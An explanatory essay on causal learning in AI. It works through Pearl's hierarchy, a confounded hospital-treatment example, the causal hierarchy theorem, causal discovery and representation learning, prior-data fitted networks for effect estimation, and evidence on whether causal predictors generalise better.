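# Causal learning systems in AI development and their implications for safety

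## How causal learning differs from learning statistical patterns

Causal learning systems are AI systems that learn what would happen if someone changed part of the world, whereas ordinary machine learning learns which things tend to occur together. A program trained on medical records may predict very accurately which patients will recover but still be a poor guide to which patients a doctor should treat, because treatment can be associated with recovery or non-recovery for reasons unrelated to its effects. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) describes its field as the science of understanding the consequences of interventions, and adds that this requires assumptions that the study of associations does not.

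The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed much of the mathematical theory, which he began publishing in the 1990s. Its role in AI is more disputed. One camp holds that developers have to build causal structure into their systems deliberately, because more of the usual data will not provide it. The other expects capable systems to acquire it through general training. The question matters for safety because a system that relies on coincidences in its training data may fail when conditions change. Both camps rely on the same few definitions and one theorem, and much of their disagreement is about what that theorem rules out.

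### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions into three levels. The first, association, covers what can be inferred from observation alone, such as what a doctor can infer about a disease from a symptom. The second, intervention, covers the effects of actions, such as whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache. The third, counterfactuals, covers how a past case would have gone if something had been different, such as whether a headache that went away after an aspirin would have gone away without it.

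*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) matches the lower two levels with kinds of machine learning. Supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict labels from examples, belongs to association, and reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the results, belongs to intervention. Pearl (2018) listed seven tasks that he said systems cannot do if they learn only associations.

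A structural causal model yields answers at all three levels. It has four parts: the variables of interest, the background (noise) variables that stand for everything the model leaves out, a function that computes each variable of interest from its direct causes and a noise term, and the probabilities of the background variables. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the model's causal diagram, which shows what depends on what but omits the exact functions.

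An invented hospital will serve as the example. Z is 1 if a patient's illness is severe and 0 if it is mild, X is 1 if the patient gets a treatment, and Y is 1 if the patient recovers. Half the patients are severe cases. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The model has three lines:

Z = 1 with probability 0.5

X = 1 with probability 0.2 + 0.6 × Z

Y = 1 with probability 0.8 + 0.1 × X − 0.5 × Z

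The words "with probability" represent the noise. For the last line, suppose each patient has a number U, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and recovers if U is below 0.8 + 0.1 × X − 0.5 × Z. A mild case then recovers with probability 0.8 untreated and 0.9 treated, and a severe case with probability 0.3 untreated and 0.4 treated. Treatment raises the probability of recovery by ten percentage points in both groups.

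### What the records show and what the treatment does

Out of 1,000 patients, the hospital's records would on average look like this:

| | Treated | of whom recovered | Untreated | of whom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 100 | 90 | 400 | 320 |
| Severe cases | 400 | 160 | 100 | 30 |
| All patients | 500 | 250 (50%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |

Someone who looks only at the bottom row sees that treated patients recover less often than untreated ones, 50% against 70%. This is because doctors are more likely to treat severe cases, and severe cases are less likely to recover. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other.

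To get from the records to the effect of the treatment takes a second kind of calculation. Write P(Y=1 | X=1) for the share of recoveries among patients whom the doctors in fact treated. It is an average over the two severity groups, weighted by how common each group is among the treated. Of the 500 treated patients 400 are severe cases, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2:

P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.32 + 0.18 = 0.50

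Among the untreated the weights are the other way round:

P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.06 + 0.64 = 0.70

Now suppose that the hospital treats everyone. Pearl's notation for this is do(X=1), and the do-operator has an exact meaning in the model: delete the line that computes X, put the constant 1 in its place, and leave every other line as it was. Severity no longer influences who gets the treatment, because the line through which it did so is gone. (The idea of representing an action by replacing an equation seems to have come from economics in the 1940s, as Bareinboim and colleagues note.) Severe cases now make up half of the treated, as they make up half of all patients, and the weights change accordingly:

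P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.20 + 0.45 = 0.65

P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.55

So treating everyone would raise recovery from 55% to 65%, although the raw records show treated patients twenty points behind. In general form, with z running over the severity groups, the two calculations are:

Observation: P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z | x)

Intervention: P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z)

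The only difference is the last factor. Statisticians call the second formula adjustment, and two facts about the hospital justify it. First, treating patients does not change how ill they were beforehand, so the mix of severities stays at P(z). Second, within each severity group, treatment and recovery are linked only by the treatment's effect, so the patients doctors treated can stand in for those the hospital would treat if it required treatment. A randomised trial gets the same answer by replacing the doctors' judgement with a coin toss, which breaks the link between severity and treatment.

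The right-hand side of the second formula contains no "do", so anyone with the table and the causal diagram can evaluate it without running an experiment. The effect is therefore identifiable, meaning that the available data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. If the hospital had not recorded severity, the effect would not be identifiable. The bottom row of the table would fit both the model above and a model without a confounder in which the treatment cuts recovery from 70% to 50%. The treatment works only in the first model, and no number of additional records of the same kind would distinguish the two.

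Confounding can also make a harmful treatment look beneficial. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a drug that doctors prescribe mostly to patients with high blood pressure, which in their model occurs only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. In the records, 74% of patients who take the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. But survival would be 25% if everyone took the drug and 40% if no one did.

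### Why a perfect experiment still leaves questions open

Knowing the effects of interventions is not enough to answer counterfactual questions, as two small models show. Let X be treatment, assigned by a fair coin, and let Y be recovery. Let U be a second fair coin, unobserved, that represents something in the patient's constitution. In the first model, Y = U, so the treatment does nothing. In the second, Y = X xor U, where "xor" gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1, so patients with U = 0 recover only with the treatment and patients with U = 1 recover only without it.

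Both models give the same observations, with each of the four combinations of X and Y occurring a quarter of the time. They also give the same experimental results. Half the patients recover whether X is set to 1 or 0, and X remains equally likely to be 0 or 1 when Y is set to either value. In both models, the treatment has no average effect, however large the trial used to measure it.

Suppose a patient got the treatment and did not recover (X = 1, Y = 0), and we want to know whether they would have recovered without it. The standard procedure has three steps, which *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) lists as abduction (inferring the noise from what happened), action (changing the equation for X) and prediction (computing the new outcome). Under Y = U, the failure to recover implies U = 0, so Y would still have been 0 without treatment.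 Under Y = X xor U, the same facts imply U = 1, because 1 xor 1 is 0. Without treatment, Y would have been 0 xor 1, which is 1, so the patient would certainly have recovered. The two models agree on all experimental results but imply opposite answers about whether the treatment caused this patient's failure to recover.

The hospital example has the same gap. With the single number U described earlier, the treatment never harms anyone, because a severe case who fails to recover with it has a U of at least 0.4 and would have failed without it too. Suppose instead that severe cases recover under treatment when U is below 0.4 and recover untreated when U is above 0.7. The recovery rates are still 40% and 30%, so the table and the adjusted effect do not change, but half of the severe cases who failed to recover under treatment would have recovered without it. An average benefit of ten points therefore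 cannot establish whether the treatment harms nobody or harms many people while helping somewhat more.

Such questions come up whenever someone has to judge a past decision. In the blood-pressure example, Bareinboim and colleagues calculate from the full model that the drug would have saved only about 2% of the patients who died without it and killed about 90% of those who survived without it. The doctors had chosen well, but neither the records nor the effect of treating every patient the same way would show this.

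They also hold that experiments cannot in general answer such questions, since nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) makes this claim more precise by presenting a test, due to Raghavan and Bareinboim, for whether a given set of physical operations could produce samples of a counterfactual quantity. The obstacle arises when a question requires two versions of the same variable in the same individual, as in the two-coin case.

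### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the two-coin models are typical. Their causal hierarchy theorem concerns "collapse", which would occur if the facts at a lower level determined all the facts at a higher one. If intervention collapsed to association, for example, one could work out all causal effects from correlations. According to the theorem, collapse almost never happens, in the sense that if one drew a structural causal model at random from any smooth distribution over such models, the probability that any two of its levels collapse would be zero.

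The result is stronger for the step from observation to intervention. Whatever the true model is, there is always a second model that matches every observational probability but differs on the effect of some intervention. The proof constructs this second model. If the true model contains any dependence between variables, the second model has a single hidden variable that drives everything, and no observed variable affects any other. If the true model contains no dependence, the second model adds a causal link whose effect cancels out in the observed data. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also concludes that, without assumptions, the observed distribution never determines all the interventional ones. The "almost" is needed because there are exceptions in the step from intervention to counterfactual. One exception is a fully deterministic system, since without noise there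 is nothing left to infer about the individual case.

The theorem applies only to someone who brings no causal assumptions, and even then it rules out answering only some causal questions about a given system from observation. The hospital calculation worked because the diagram was available and severity was recorded. Bareinboim and colleagues show that, given a correct diagram and no hidden common causes, observational data determine the effect of every intervention. When there are hidden common causes, only some effects can be computed. Pearl's do-calculus, a set of three rules for replacing expressions that contain "do" with expressions that don't, finds the formula whenever the diagram and the data permit one. The theorem does rule out getting the diagram from observational data without causal assumptions, and more computing power does not help because the data do not contain the missing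 information.

### Why mechanisms carry over to new conditions

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and those it is used in. These shifts are a persistent problem for machine learning, and much of the practical appeal of causal models is that they may handle them better.

A second hospital might have the same kinds of patients and the same treatment, but doctors with the opposite habit, who treat 20% of severe cases and 80% of mild ones. Recovery would then be 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.80 among the treated and 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.40 among the untreated. If a program had learned in the first hospital that half of treated patients recover, its estimate would be thirty points too low in the second. A program that used treatment as a sign of severity would do worse, because severe cases make up 80% of treated patients in the first hospital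 and 20% in the second. The line of the model that computes recovery from treatment and severity is the same in both hospitals, and treating everyone instead of no one still raises recovery by ten points.

The reason is that an intervention replaces one line of the model and leaves the others unchanged. A new hospital policy is an intervention on the line for X, so someone who has learned the lines separately can swap in the new one and recompute. If the second hospital also saw sicker patients, with 90% severe cases, they would replace the line for Z as well and get 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.45 with treatment for all and 0.35 with treatment for none. Someone who has learned only the overall correlation between treatment and recovery can't do this, because the correlation depends on all three lines and they can't be separated from it.

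A predictor without causal knowledge can be just as robust if it happens to use the right inputs. A program that uses both treatment and severity to predict recovery has in effect learned the recovery line, and will do well in both hospitals. Causal knowledge gives us a reason to trust that relation over others that fit the training data equally well.

The argument also assumes that the mechanism stays fixed. If the disease became resistant to the drug, the recovery line would change and the causal model would fail along with the predictor. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) makes this point about electronic health records. Read causally, the phrase "the same biological mechanism at every site" means that setting a patient's physiological state to a given value would have the same result in every hospital. The paper proves a limit on how far records can be used to separate physiology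 from the way a hospital delivers care. Where that limit applies, the data do not show which part of a learned relation will hold at other hospitals.

### Four things that people call causal

Much confusion about "causal AI" comes from the range of activities that share the name.

The hospital calculation uses statistics to estimate one effect. People supply the variables and the diagram, then compute the estimate from the data. Economists and epidemiologists do this routinely, and it does not require a machine to understand anything.

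Causal discovery tries to infer the diagram from data on known variables. The hierarchy theorem applies to it directly. *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule* (2019) points out that any joint distribution over two variables fits an arrow from X to Y just as well as one from Y to X. With three variables, the data sometimes narrow the possibilities. If A and B are unrelated to each other but each is related to C, the natural interpretation is that A and B both cause C. This interpretation relies on an assumption called faithfulness, which here means that A and B are uncorrelated because they are unconnected, not because two influences happen to cancel. Under such assumptions, researchers can often recover parts of the diagram from observation alone.

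Both of these tasks require a table with columns such as "severity". In causal representation learning, the system tries to learn the variables themselves, and the relations between them, from raw data such as images or text. No single pixel in a scan causes recovery, so the system has to find a pattern of pixels that corresponds to a quantity that someone could in principle change and that has effects of its own. This adds further ambiguity, because many different sets of variables could summarise the same images.

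Finally, "causal" can describe what a neural network has learned in training, even if nobody designed it to represent causes. Such a network may have a causal world model, which is an internal model of its environment that correctly predicts the effects of interventions. Whether it does is an empirical question about its behaviour and internal workings. A network can have a causal world model without any component labelled as a diagram. A product sold as causal AI, meanwhile, can estimate effects competently and have no such model of the wider world. Some theorists argue that any agent able to cope with enough changes in its surroundings must have a causal world model.

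### Could a system learn causality like anything else?

Many people in machine learning doubt that causality deserves this special treatment. They see "do" as simply a notion that matters for many prediction tasks, and they think a good enough learner would pick up how the world responds to actions just as it picks up other features of its environment. It would then correctly predict, for example, what would happen if a particular patient took a drug. Some statisticians have related doubts. The review *"The Book of Why" by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), on Andrew Gelman's blog, accepts a division of labour between qualitative claims about the direction of causes and quantitative modelling of their size, but questions whether the do-operator makes sense as a general construct.

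In *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference*, Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025) make the most careful recent case that ordinary probability theory can answer causal questions. They use the example of a survey of people who choose their own dose of aspirin. People with worse headaches take more, so dose and headache length can rise together even though aspirin shortens headaches. To find the effect of assigning a dose, they write down one probability model that covers both the survey and a second world in which someone sets the dose. In the second world, dose no longer depends on severity, but severity has the same distribution as in the survey, and headache length depends on dose and severity in the same way. Ordinary probability theory then gives the right answer without the do-operator, because the relationship between dose and headache length in the second world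 reflects only aspirin's real effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues regard the do-operator as useful shorthand, and think that much of the disagreement comes from using the word "statistical" only for correlations among observed variables.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues seem to be right about the notation. But their method has to assume that headache length responds to dose and severity in the same way in both worlds, and that the assigned dose does not affect severity. These assumptions serve the same purpose as the arrows in Pearl's diagrams, and the survey contains neither. If we assumed instead that the dose determines severity, the same survey data would fit equally well, but wherever higher doses went with longer headaches, the data would imply that aspirin prolongs headaches. Mlodozeniec and colleagues concede that causal questions require significant modelling assumptions, so they and Pearl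 do not really disagree on this point.

The objection then has to be that a learner could get the causal information from a source other than a human modeller. The theorem is an obstacle if the learner has only passive observations. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) tries to measure how far such observations fall short. It constructs families of systems in which a short, fixed-length description is enough to answer every observational question, while the description needed to answer interventional questions grows with the square of the system's size. Even infinite observational data would not close this gap. These are worst cases, chosen to make the gap large, so they show that training on prediction does not necessarily produce competence about interventions, but they do not show how often it does in practice.

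A learner may have more than passive observations, though. A reinforcement learner observes the results of its own actions. A language model only reads its training text, but that text carries information about interventions because people use it to report experiments, give instructions and explain why things went wrong. Both learners could learn causes as one more feature of the environment without contradicting the theorem. But anything they learn beyond association must come from interventions in the data or from assumptions built into the learner, and it is unclear how much of either large trained networks have.

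## The case for building causal structure into AI systems

The hierarchy theorem implies that observations alone do not settle what an intervention would do, so the missing information has to come from somewhere else. People who want to build causal structure into AI systems would rather supply that information deliberately than hope that training does. Pearl argues for this in *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research* (2020), a post on a UCLA blog. He rejects the view that all knowledge comes from data, so that a simple learner with enough data would eventually learn everything people know, including cause and effect. He allows that evolution may have worked this way but thinks it is a bad strategy for research.

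Pearl argues that evolution is slow, while many problems in health or economics come with little data and need a quick answer. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, data were sparse and unreliable, and people had to act mainly on existing models of epidemics. He also holds that the form in which a machine stores knowledge limits how that knowledge can be used. Conditional probabilities alone do not give the effects of a policy, wherever they came from. And since people use the results to choose policies, assign blame or explain events, the results must be expressed in the causal terms people think in.

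Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, replied by email that babies and chimpanzees learn about cause and effect without being given a theory, and that a robot might have to do the same. He expected such learners to rely on a richer kind of data, observations that include the effects of their own or others' interventions. Pearl answered that a baby learns more than a chimpanzee from the same stimuli because it starts with a richer inborn template, and that causal modelling offers a mathematical version of that template. Bengio agreed and called the template an inductive bias, the machine-learning term for an assumption that steers a learner towards some solutions over others. By the end, neither disputed that something has to be built in, but they had not settled how specific it must be, which could range from a diagram for every problem to a general expectation that the world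 consists of variables that act on one another.

In *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues propose two general expectations. The first is that the world consists of independent mechanisms. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) explains that independence means changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged, and knowing one tells you nothing about the others. The second, which Schölkopf and colleagues call sparse mechanism shift, is that usually only a few mechanisms change when conditions change.

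The invented hospital, where doctors treat 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones, shows what a learner could gain from this. Seven probabilities fully describe severity, treatment and recovery there. In causal order, they are the share of severe cases, two treatment rates and four recovery rates. Only the two treatment rates differ at the second hospital, where doctors have the opposite habit. One could also describe the same patients in reverse order, using the share who recover, the share treated among those who did and did not recover, and the share of severe cases in each of the four resulting groups. Six of these seven numbers differ between the hospitals. For example, severe cases make up 64% of the treated patients who recovered in the first hospital and 10% in the second. Both descriptions fit both hospitals perfectly, but a learner that uses the causal one has much less to relearn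 after moving between them.

Bareinboim, who directs the Causal Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at Columbia University, co-wrote *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021), which builds in causal structure more explicitly. The paper shows that the hierarchy theorem still holds for neural networks, however flexible they are. It therefore introduces the neural causal model, a structural causal model in which each function is a neural network and a causal diagram fixes which variables feed into which. To test whether the data determine an effect, one trains two such models. Both must reproduce the observations and respect the diagram, but one maximizes the effect and the other minimizes it. If they give the same value, the effect is identifiable and that value is the estimate. Otherwise, more data of the same kind will not help.

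For robots, the argument is more practical. *The Essential Role of Causality in Foundation World Models for Embodied AI* (Gupta, Gong and colleagues, 2024) points out that a robot needs to predict the effects of its own actions, for example that a cup will break if nobody opens the drawer it is meant to land in. Recordings labelled with actions are scarce and expensive, while internet video is plentiful but purely observational, and the paper argues that making use of the video requires causal assumptions. It also acknowledges the weaknesses of classical causal methods. These methods take the variables as given and look for causal links between them, but camera images do not arrive as well-defined variables. The conditions for identifiability often fail and are hard to check. Each effect also needs its own assumptions, which suits a single medical study better than a machine that has to work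 anywhere. Newer methods try to address these problems.

### Finding the arrows with independence tests

A bell Z rings if at least one of two fair coins, X and Y, comes up heads. The causal diagram is X → Z ← Y. Over all tosses, knowing X doesn't help you predict Y. When the bell rings, three equally likely combinations are possible, and X is heads in two of them, so the probability that X is heads is 2/3. But if you also know that Y was tails, X must have been heads. The coins are independent overall but become dependent once you know Z. If there are no hidden common causes and no influences cancel out, only arrows pointing into Z from both sides produce this pattern, so a program can identify that structure from observations.

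A chain and a fork can produce the same observational data but respond differently to an intervention. In a chain, X → Z → Y, suppose X is a fair coin, Z matches X 90% of the time, and Y matches Z 80% of the time. In a fork, X ← Z → Y, suppose Z is the fair coin, X matches it 90% of the time, and Y matches it 80% of the time. The probability that all three are heads is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36 in both, and the other seven combinations also have equal probabilities, because P(x) × P(z | x) = P(z) × P(x | z). In both, X and Y match 74% of the time, and X gives no further information about Y once you know Z. But if someone sets X to heads, Y comes up heads 74% of the time in the chain and 50% of the time in the fork.

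The standard algorithms build on these facts. They start by joining every pair of variables with a line, then delete the line between any two variables that are independent, either outright or once some set of other variables is known. Next they look for places where X and Y both connect to Z but not to each other. If Z was not in the set that made X and Y independent, both arrows must point into Z. The algorithms then add a few more arrows using the rule that the diagram may contain no loops and no extra patterns of this sort, and leave the remaining lines undirected. Some other algorithms recover more directions by also assuming, for instance, that every effect is linear and that the noise does not follow a bell curve.

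The appeal is clearest where experiments are expensive. In *Peacocks Eating Ice Cream*, Johnson describes a Carnegie Mellon University group, led by Kun Zhang and Peter Spirtes, that applies causal discovery to genetic data to try to learn which genes regulate which without testing each one in the laboratory. Humans have about 20,000 genes, or about 200 million pairs. A test with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand could produce up to 200,000 false links from testing pairs alone, and each mistake can lead to errors in the direction of other causal links. The group also draws on datasets in which researchers have already established causes and effects, which probably matters given this risk of error. Johnson reports high accuracy in predicting the results of removing genes but gives no figures.

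### Finding the variables themselves

Causal representation learning starts with raw data rather than a list of variables, and the data may not reveal what the underlying variables are. Suppose two hidden quantities, A and B, are independent, each follows a bell curve with variance 1, and neither affects the other. One sensor records A + B and the other records A − B. The two readings also follow bell curves, each with variance 2, and are independent. Someone who sees only the readings could conclude that each sensor directly measures a separate quantity, and no amount of further data of this kind would prove them wrong.

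Data from a second environment can show whether each sensor measures a separate quantity or both sensors mix A and B. Suppose something there raises the variance of A from 1 to 4 and leaves B's variance at 1. Both readings now have variance 5, and they have become correlated. If each sensor measured a separate quantity, both quantities must have changed and become correlated, whereas if the sensors mix A and B, only A changed. If the hidden quantities are independent in both environments, only the mixing explanation fits, and the data determine A and B up to their units of measurement. Half the sum of the readings gives A, and half their difference gives B.

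The example is easy because neither quantity affects the other. When hidden variables can cause one another, more interventions are needed. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) proves that when all the relations are linear, one intervention on each hidden variable is enough. It also proves that if even one hidden variable lacks an intervention, different causal models can fit all the data. Later theoretical papers, including *Identifying General Mechanism Shifts in Linear Causal Representations* (2024), study which interventions or environments are enough.

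These results strengthen the case for causal representation learning but also show how much it requires of the data. A camera image depends on thousands of hidden quantities, and nobody has a list of them, let alone a dataset in which each one changes on its own. A robot could create some of these changes by moving things. A system that learns from internet images needs the changes to be in its data already, and the proofs provide no way to check whether they are.

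### Networks that train on simulated causes

Researchers have recently tried to avoid case-by-case assumptions by training a network on many simulated causal systems so that it learns to do causal inference on new data. The technique comes from prior-data fitted networks (PFNs), which take a whole table of data as input and return predictions in one pass, without further training. TabPFN, the best known, only makes ordinary predictions, but *Do-PFN* (Robertson, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) adapts the technique to predict the effects of interventions.

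Do-PFN's training examples come entirely from a simulator. The simulator draws a random structural causal model, with its own diagram, functions and noise, and generates a table of passive observations from it. It then generates more individuals from the same model, records their characteristics before treatment, sets their treatment from outside the model, and computes the outcome. The network receives the passive table together with one new individual's characteristics and assigned treatment, and must predict that individual's outcome. Training repeats this for millions of simulated models. The network is small by current standards, with 7.3 million parameters, and took 48 hours to train on one graphics card.

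Robertson and colleagues tested Do-PFN on six kinds of causal set-up, with 100 simulated datasets for each. It predicted the results of interventions better than ordinary predictors did, and about as well as methods that had the true causal diagram. They also trained a control network on the same simulated systems, but only to predict passive observations. The control did much worse, so Do-PFN's gain must come from the interventions in its training examples. When a hidden confounder made the effect unidentifiable, Do-PFN gave a wide range of answers that roughly matched the true uncertainty.

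This is consistent with the hierarchy theorem because the simulator supplies the causal assumptions. Robertson and colleagues prove that their training gives the best possible approximation on average over the simulated systems, but stress that this does not mean the network can estimate every causal effect. How well it works on real data depends on how closely the simulations resemble reality, and their evidence on that is thin. They used two real datasets, on smartphone sales and law school admissions, but took the "true" effects from causal diagrams that experts accept, not from experiments.

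Several similar networks followed, which differ mainly in what their simulators assume:

| Network | Simulated systems | What the network predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Do-PFN | Very varied, including systems with hidden confounders | The outcome under a given treatment |
| Use What You Know | Equally varied, but the user can state which variables affect which | The outcome under a given treatment |
| CausalPFN | Treatment depends only on recorded variables | The expected outcome under each treatment |
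| CausalFM | A separate collection, and a separate network, for each set of identifying assumptions | The treatment's effect on an individual |

These choices appear to matter a great deal. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) compared three of the networks on data modelled on a US job-training programme. CausalPFN's estimate of the average effect was off by 17% on one version of the data. Do-PFN and CausalFM were off by around 90% because they shrank the effect almost to zero. A classical weighting method estimated the average effect best. CausalPFN assumes no hidden confounders, which is true of this benchmark by construction, so the result does not show how well it would do where that assumption fails.

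Do-PFN's errors seem to be at least partly fixable. In *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks*, Danisman, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept its simulator but trained the network to predict each simulated individual's outcomes with and without treatment together. Only one of these outcomes can be observed for a real patient, but a simulator can compute both. Across five datasets, this training cut the average relative error in Do-PFN's estimate of the average effect from 0.89 to 0.31, but it did not significantly improve CausalPFN on the same benchmark. Training on both outcomes also lets the network learn how they are related in the same person. Neither observation nor experiment can establish that relationship, so the network's answers about individual patients rely even more on the simulator than its averages do. Danisman and colleagues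 conclude that such networks "do not solve causal inference" at the current stage.

More real data may not correct a bias that a network learned from its simulator either. In *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026) found that training can bias a network toward estimates that allow for very little confounding, even by variables in the table, and that this bias can persist however large the table gets. Their proposed remedy comes from classical statistics.

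An extreme version of the fault, applied to the hospital's records, shows how the remedy works. Suppose a network ignores severity and predicts recovery for 50% of treated patients and 70% of untreated ones, so that its estimate of the effect is minus twenty points. For each group of treated patients, take the gap between the real recovery rate and the prediction, multiply it by the group's share of all patients, and divide by the chance that such patients get treated. Treated mild cases are 10% of all patients, recovered 40 points more often than the network predicted, and had a 20% chance of treatment:

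0.1 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.20

Treated severe cases did ten points worse than predicted:

0.4 × (−0.1) / 0.8 = −0.05

Adding both to the prediction raises the predicted recovery rate with treatment from 50% to 65%. The same steps lower the rate without treatment from 70% to 55%, which gives the correct difference of ten percentage points. The correction works only because the hospital recorded severity.

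If a classical formula has to correct the network's estimates, one could instead combine the formula with a good general predictor and skip the causal training. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) tested this on six benchmarks. TabPFN combined with a causal estimator had the lowest error on three, while CausalPFN and CausalFM had the lowest on one each. *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (2026), not yet peer-reviewed, found that with enough data the confidence intervals from such combinations contained the true effect about as often as they should. With 200 cases, the intervals contained it much less often unless the researchers fitted and evaluated the model on separate parts of the data. The choice of formula also matters. In the simulated clinical scenarios of *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026), one common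 way of using TabPFN gave highly biased estimates, and fitting separate models to treated and untreated patients only partly corrected them.

Work continues on harder versions of the task. *A Foundation Model for Policy In-Context Longitudinal Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) deals with treatments that change over time, and *DCD-PFN* (2026) aims to recover the diagram itself. *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026) tries to add a warning when an estimate is unreliable, which, according to the paper, earlier networks lack.

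The ordinary architecture of these networks may be their most interesting feature for the larger dispute. Do-PFN is a transformer, the same general kind of network as a language model, and Robertson and colleagues added little to it beyond a marker for the treatment column. The causal structure comes from the training data. This is good evidence that developers can deliberately build in causal competence, but it also suggests that a general-purpose network could acquire some of it from any data with enough interventions.

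### Do causal models need less data?

Advocates also argue that causal models are more efficient. Twenty variables that can each be 0 or 1 have 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible combinations. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, a full description needs 1,048,575 numbers. If the variables fall into four groups of five, with no connection between groups, each group needs only 2^5 − 1 = 31 numbers, for a total of 4 × 31 = 124.

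The saving comes from assuming that the groups are independent, so someone who made that assumption with no view about causes would also need 124 numbers. The same holds when all the variables are connected. If the twenty variables form a chain in which each depends directly only on the one before it, the description needs 1 + 19 × 2 = 39 numbers. A description with every arrow reversed also needs 39 and fits the data equally well, but it gives the wrong effect for almost every intervention.

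Causal knowledge can help find such savings. If one cause has ten otherwise unrelated effects, starting from the cause takes 1 + 10 × 2 = 21 numbers, while starting from the effects and adding the cause last takes 2,047. But a program could find the shorter description simply by searching for sparse models, and simple spam filters have this form, with "spam or not" in the place of the cause and the words of the message as its effects. The two hospitals provide a better efficiency argument, because causal order left two numbers to relearn instead of six. That saving depends on the direction of the arrows and appears only when conditions change.

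### Do causal predictors cope better with new conditions?

If causal mechanisms are stable and other correlations are not, a program that predicts from causes should do better in new settings. One way to train such a program is invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) illustrates it with chest X-rays. One hospital takes sharper images, mostly of high-risk patients, so sharpness predicts disease there but not elsewhere. The method trains on data from several hospitals at once and searches for features for which the same predictor is best at every hospital. This rules out sharpness and should leave anatomical signs of disease.

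The best-known early tests did not favour causal methods. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training methods, including invariant risk minimisation, on seven collections of images from different sources. Ordinary training, which simply minimises average error, did as well as any of the special methods when all were tuned with equal care. *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) reports a more direct test on tables of data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each of 16 prediction tasks, it compares models trained only on features that plausibly cause the outcome with models trained on all the features, testing both in places or groups absent from the training data. The models with all the features were more accurate in every task, in both familiar and new conditions.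 Methods designed to find stable causal relations did no better than ordinary models trained on the causal features.

Defenders of causal methods can reply that these tests did not include the kinds of shift the methods are meant for. Suppose one program predicts an outcome from its causes and is right 75% of the time, while another uses a consequence of the outcome that matches it 90% of the time in the training data. If the match drops to 80% in a new place, the second program is still five points more accurate. It is less accurate than the first only if the match falls below 75%. If the relation reverses, as the doctors' habits did between the two hospitals, it will do worse than a coin toss. Both studies used ordinary variation between datasets, places and groups, where the match may rarely fall below 75%.

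The reply explains why the models with all the features held up, but not why the causal models lost at least as much accuracy in new conditions as the others did, which Nastl and Hardt also found. If the causes of an outcome work the same way everywhere, that should not happen so regularly. Either the mechanisms changed or the data left out important causes, and in both cases the guarantee does not apply. The results suggest that predicting from causes sacrifices some accuracy in ordinary conditions for protection against large changes of a particular kind. That may be worthwhile for a system whose rare failures would be disasters, but it is a weaker claim than the original one.

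### A claimed proof that causal structure is necessary

Fokoué makes a much stronger claim. His "Statistical Necessity Theorem" is meant to show that any learning algorithm guaranteed to perform well in new conditions must encode causal structure. The theorem assumes that one structural causal model governs all environments and that every feature is either "spurious" or "causally invariant". Under these assumptions, Fokoué claims that any predictor that uses a spurious feature does worse in its worst environment than the causal predictor, that the causal predictor does equally well in every environment, and that ordinary training in a single environment will pick up spurious features.

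The proof wrongly treats a feature as causal if its relation to the outcome never changes. A laboratory test that responds to a disease in the same way everywhere does not cause the disease. If hospitals differ only in how many of their patients were exposed to the disease, patients with the same exposure and test result are equally likely to have it at every hospital. A program that uses both features also predicts better than one that uses exposure alone. So a system can work in all of these hospitals while relying on an effect of the disease.

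The claim about spurious features is also false as stated. Suppose that, in the example with 75% and 90%, the feature's lowest match with the outcome in any environment is 80%. The feature is spurious by Fokoué's definition because its relation to the outcome changes between environments, yet a program that uses it is 80% accurate in its worst environment, compared with 75% for the causal predictor. Fokoué shows that using such a feature lowers accuracy when its relation to the outcome changes. He does not show that this loss exceeds the accuracy gained from the feature, and Nastl and Hardt's results suggest that in practice it often does not.

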